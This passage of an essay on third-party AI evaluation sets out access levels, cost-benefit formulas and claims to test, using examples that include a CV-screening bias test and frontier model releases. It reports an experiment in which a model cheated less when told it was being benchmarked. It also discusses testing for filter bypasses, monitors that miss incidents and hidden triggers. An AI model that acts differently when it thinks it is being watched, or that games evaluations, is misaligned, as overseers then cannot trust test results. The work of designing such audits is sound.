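Black-box access is enough to check whether a CV-screening tool is biased between men and women. The tester submits 2,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the decisions differ for 60 CVs, and 42 of those differences favour the man. If the tool were unbiased, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3 times in 1,000. At 10 cents each, the 4,000 submissions cost $400.

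The tool might still put women at a disadvantage by marking down career breaks, so the tester should vary other details of the CVs too. The most useful documents are the instructions given to the model, the version and settings in use, and records of real decisions, including the applicants' gender where the firm can lawfully share it. The firm can also pass on the model card and the documents it received from the model's developer, but it can't offer white-box access to a model it rents.

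The formula can compare any two options, such as reading the firm's documents and running a test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of serious bias, and finding it would avoid a loss of $2 million, mostly to rejected applicants. If the documents alone would reveal the bias 10 percent of the time and a month-long test 60 percent of the time, the test is worth $200,000 more than the documents and costs about $30,000. If white-box access would raise the detection rate to only 65 percent, it would be worth another $20,000, less than the $58,000 cost of two specialists for a month.

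*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that when a test uses information from both companies, each should receive the findings about its own system without the other's confidential information. The firm could then learn how the model handles CVs without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

### A minor update to a frontier model

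Suppose a developer claims that an update is no more dangerous than the version outsiders have already tested. A clear rise in dangerous abilities, or a drop in the success of the safeguards, would disprove this.

The developer may not have to commission an outside test. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the EU code, companies that sign the code can skip outside evaluators if they can't appoint a qualified one or if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similarity.

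This is a reasonable way to save scarce evaluators for riskier models, but similar scores can hide a change in behaviour. The version numbers of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest a minor update, but in peralice's small experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark sharply reduced its cheating, while Fable 5.1 had barely reacted.

AL1 is a sensible starting point. The testers should have access to both versions at once, with and without safeguards, and use the same tasks, tools and token budget for each. They also need a list of everything the developer changed and the developer's internal results for both versions. The testers and the developer can agree beforehand on what would show that the update isn't minor, such as a rise of more than 5 percentage points on hacking tests. If that happens, the testers move up to AL2.

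If an update has only a 0.2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, and the other figures match the original example, deeper access is worth $120,000, far below its cost of $1.1 million. But ten such updates together have about a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, so a deeper test may make sense after several of them, though too late to prevent harm from the earlier ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit conclusion come with the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change, so that people don't keep relying on an old test after a series of small updates.

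### A frontier model with a large jump in ability

Suppose a new model can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert a week, and its predecessor could not. The developer wants to release it to the public and rely on filters to prevent misuse. This involves several claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would show it false | Least access | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
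| The filters stop criminals from using the hacking ability | An expert gets a working attack past the final filters | Black-box access to the finished product, with the filters' responses | Filter design and known weaknesses, in confidence |
| Even without filters, the model can't break into a well-defended network | A reduced-safeguard version does so after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning through an interface, with a large token budget | The developer's own test methods and results |
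| The model behaves as well in real use as in tests | It behaves worse when testers steer it away from suspecting a test | Steering through an interface | Records of internal use |
| The company would notice if the model misbehaved | Its monitors miss a staged incident | Embedded evaluators who can inspect monitoring and talk to staff | Incident reports and rules for handling alarms |

Charnock and colleagues' guidance points to AL3 here, but none of these four claims requires gradients or a full breakdown of the training data. A sponsor who requests access for each claim separately can therefore ask for less access to the model than AL3 provides, but will also need embedded evaluators, which AL3 doesn't include. If someone suspects that the model has a deliberately hidden trigger, that adds a further claim, which does justify white-box access and a search of the training data.

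With a model this capable, dollar figures for L may be little more than guesses. The comparison is simpler if a missed fault and a theft of the model would do about equal damage, and so much of it that the cost of testing hardly matters. L then cancels out, and deeper access is worthwhile if p × (d₂ − d₁) is larger than the added chance of theft. With p at 2 percent and a gain of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.6 percent, or about 1 in 170. Steering through an interface is much more likely to stay below that limit than handing over a copy of the weights.

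### Whether companies act on the findings

Finding a fault avoids a loss only if somebody acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper and three colleagues examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 1,120 findings, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 (86 percent).

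The study counted a response only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. This excludes quiet or uncredited fixes, so the remaining 14 percent is probably well below the share of findings that companies acted on. But outsiders can't easily check a quiet fix, and governments didn't make up for the lack of public responses. In a wider group of 211 adverse findings, the study documented some effect on policy for 40, and only one case involved binding action.

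The value calculation should include r, the chance that a finding leads to effective action:

benefit = p × (d₂ − d₁) × r × L

In the original example, deeper access is worth its cost only if r is at least 92 percent. If r were 14 percent, the benefit would be only $168,000. Nobody knows the true value of r, and it probably differs a lot between a test that a company commissioned and an unsolicited academic paper.

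A company's promise to act on what testers find is sometimes worth more than deeper access. If the company acted on half of the serious faults found, deeper access would be worth $0.6 million. If the testers instead kept the cheaper access, with its 40 percent chance of finding a fault, and the company acted on all of the serious faults found rather than half, the gain would be 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.50 × $200 million, or $0.8 million. The promise also adds little to the risk of leaks.

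Before the test starts, the sponsor should therefore get the company to agree on which results would delay a release, restrict it or require a fix. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee accountable for the response. The company would publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board, and particularly serious ones to a government body if other channels failed.

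The company also needs to show that its fix worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the company document and justify the fix, and that the evaluator then retest the system and check that the fix hasn't caused related problems. For the hiring tool, this could mean running the 2,000 pairs of CVs again, along with new ones that the firm hasn't seen, before employers use the tool again.
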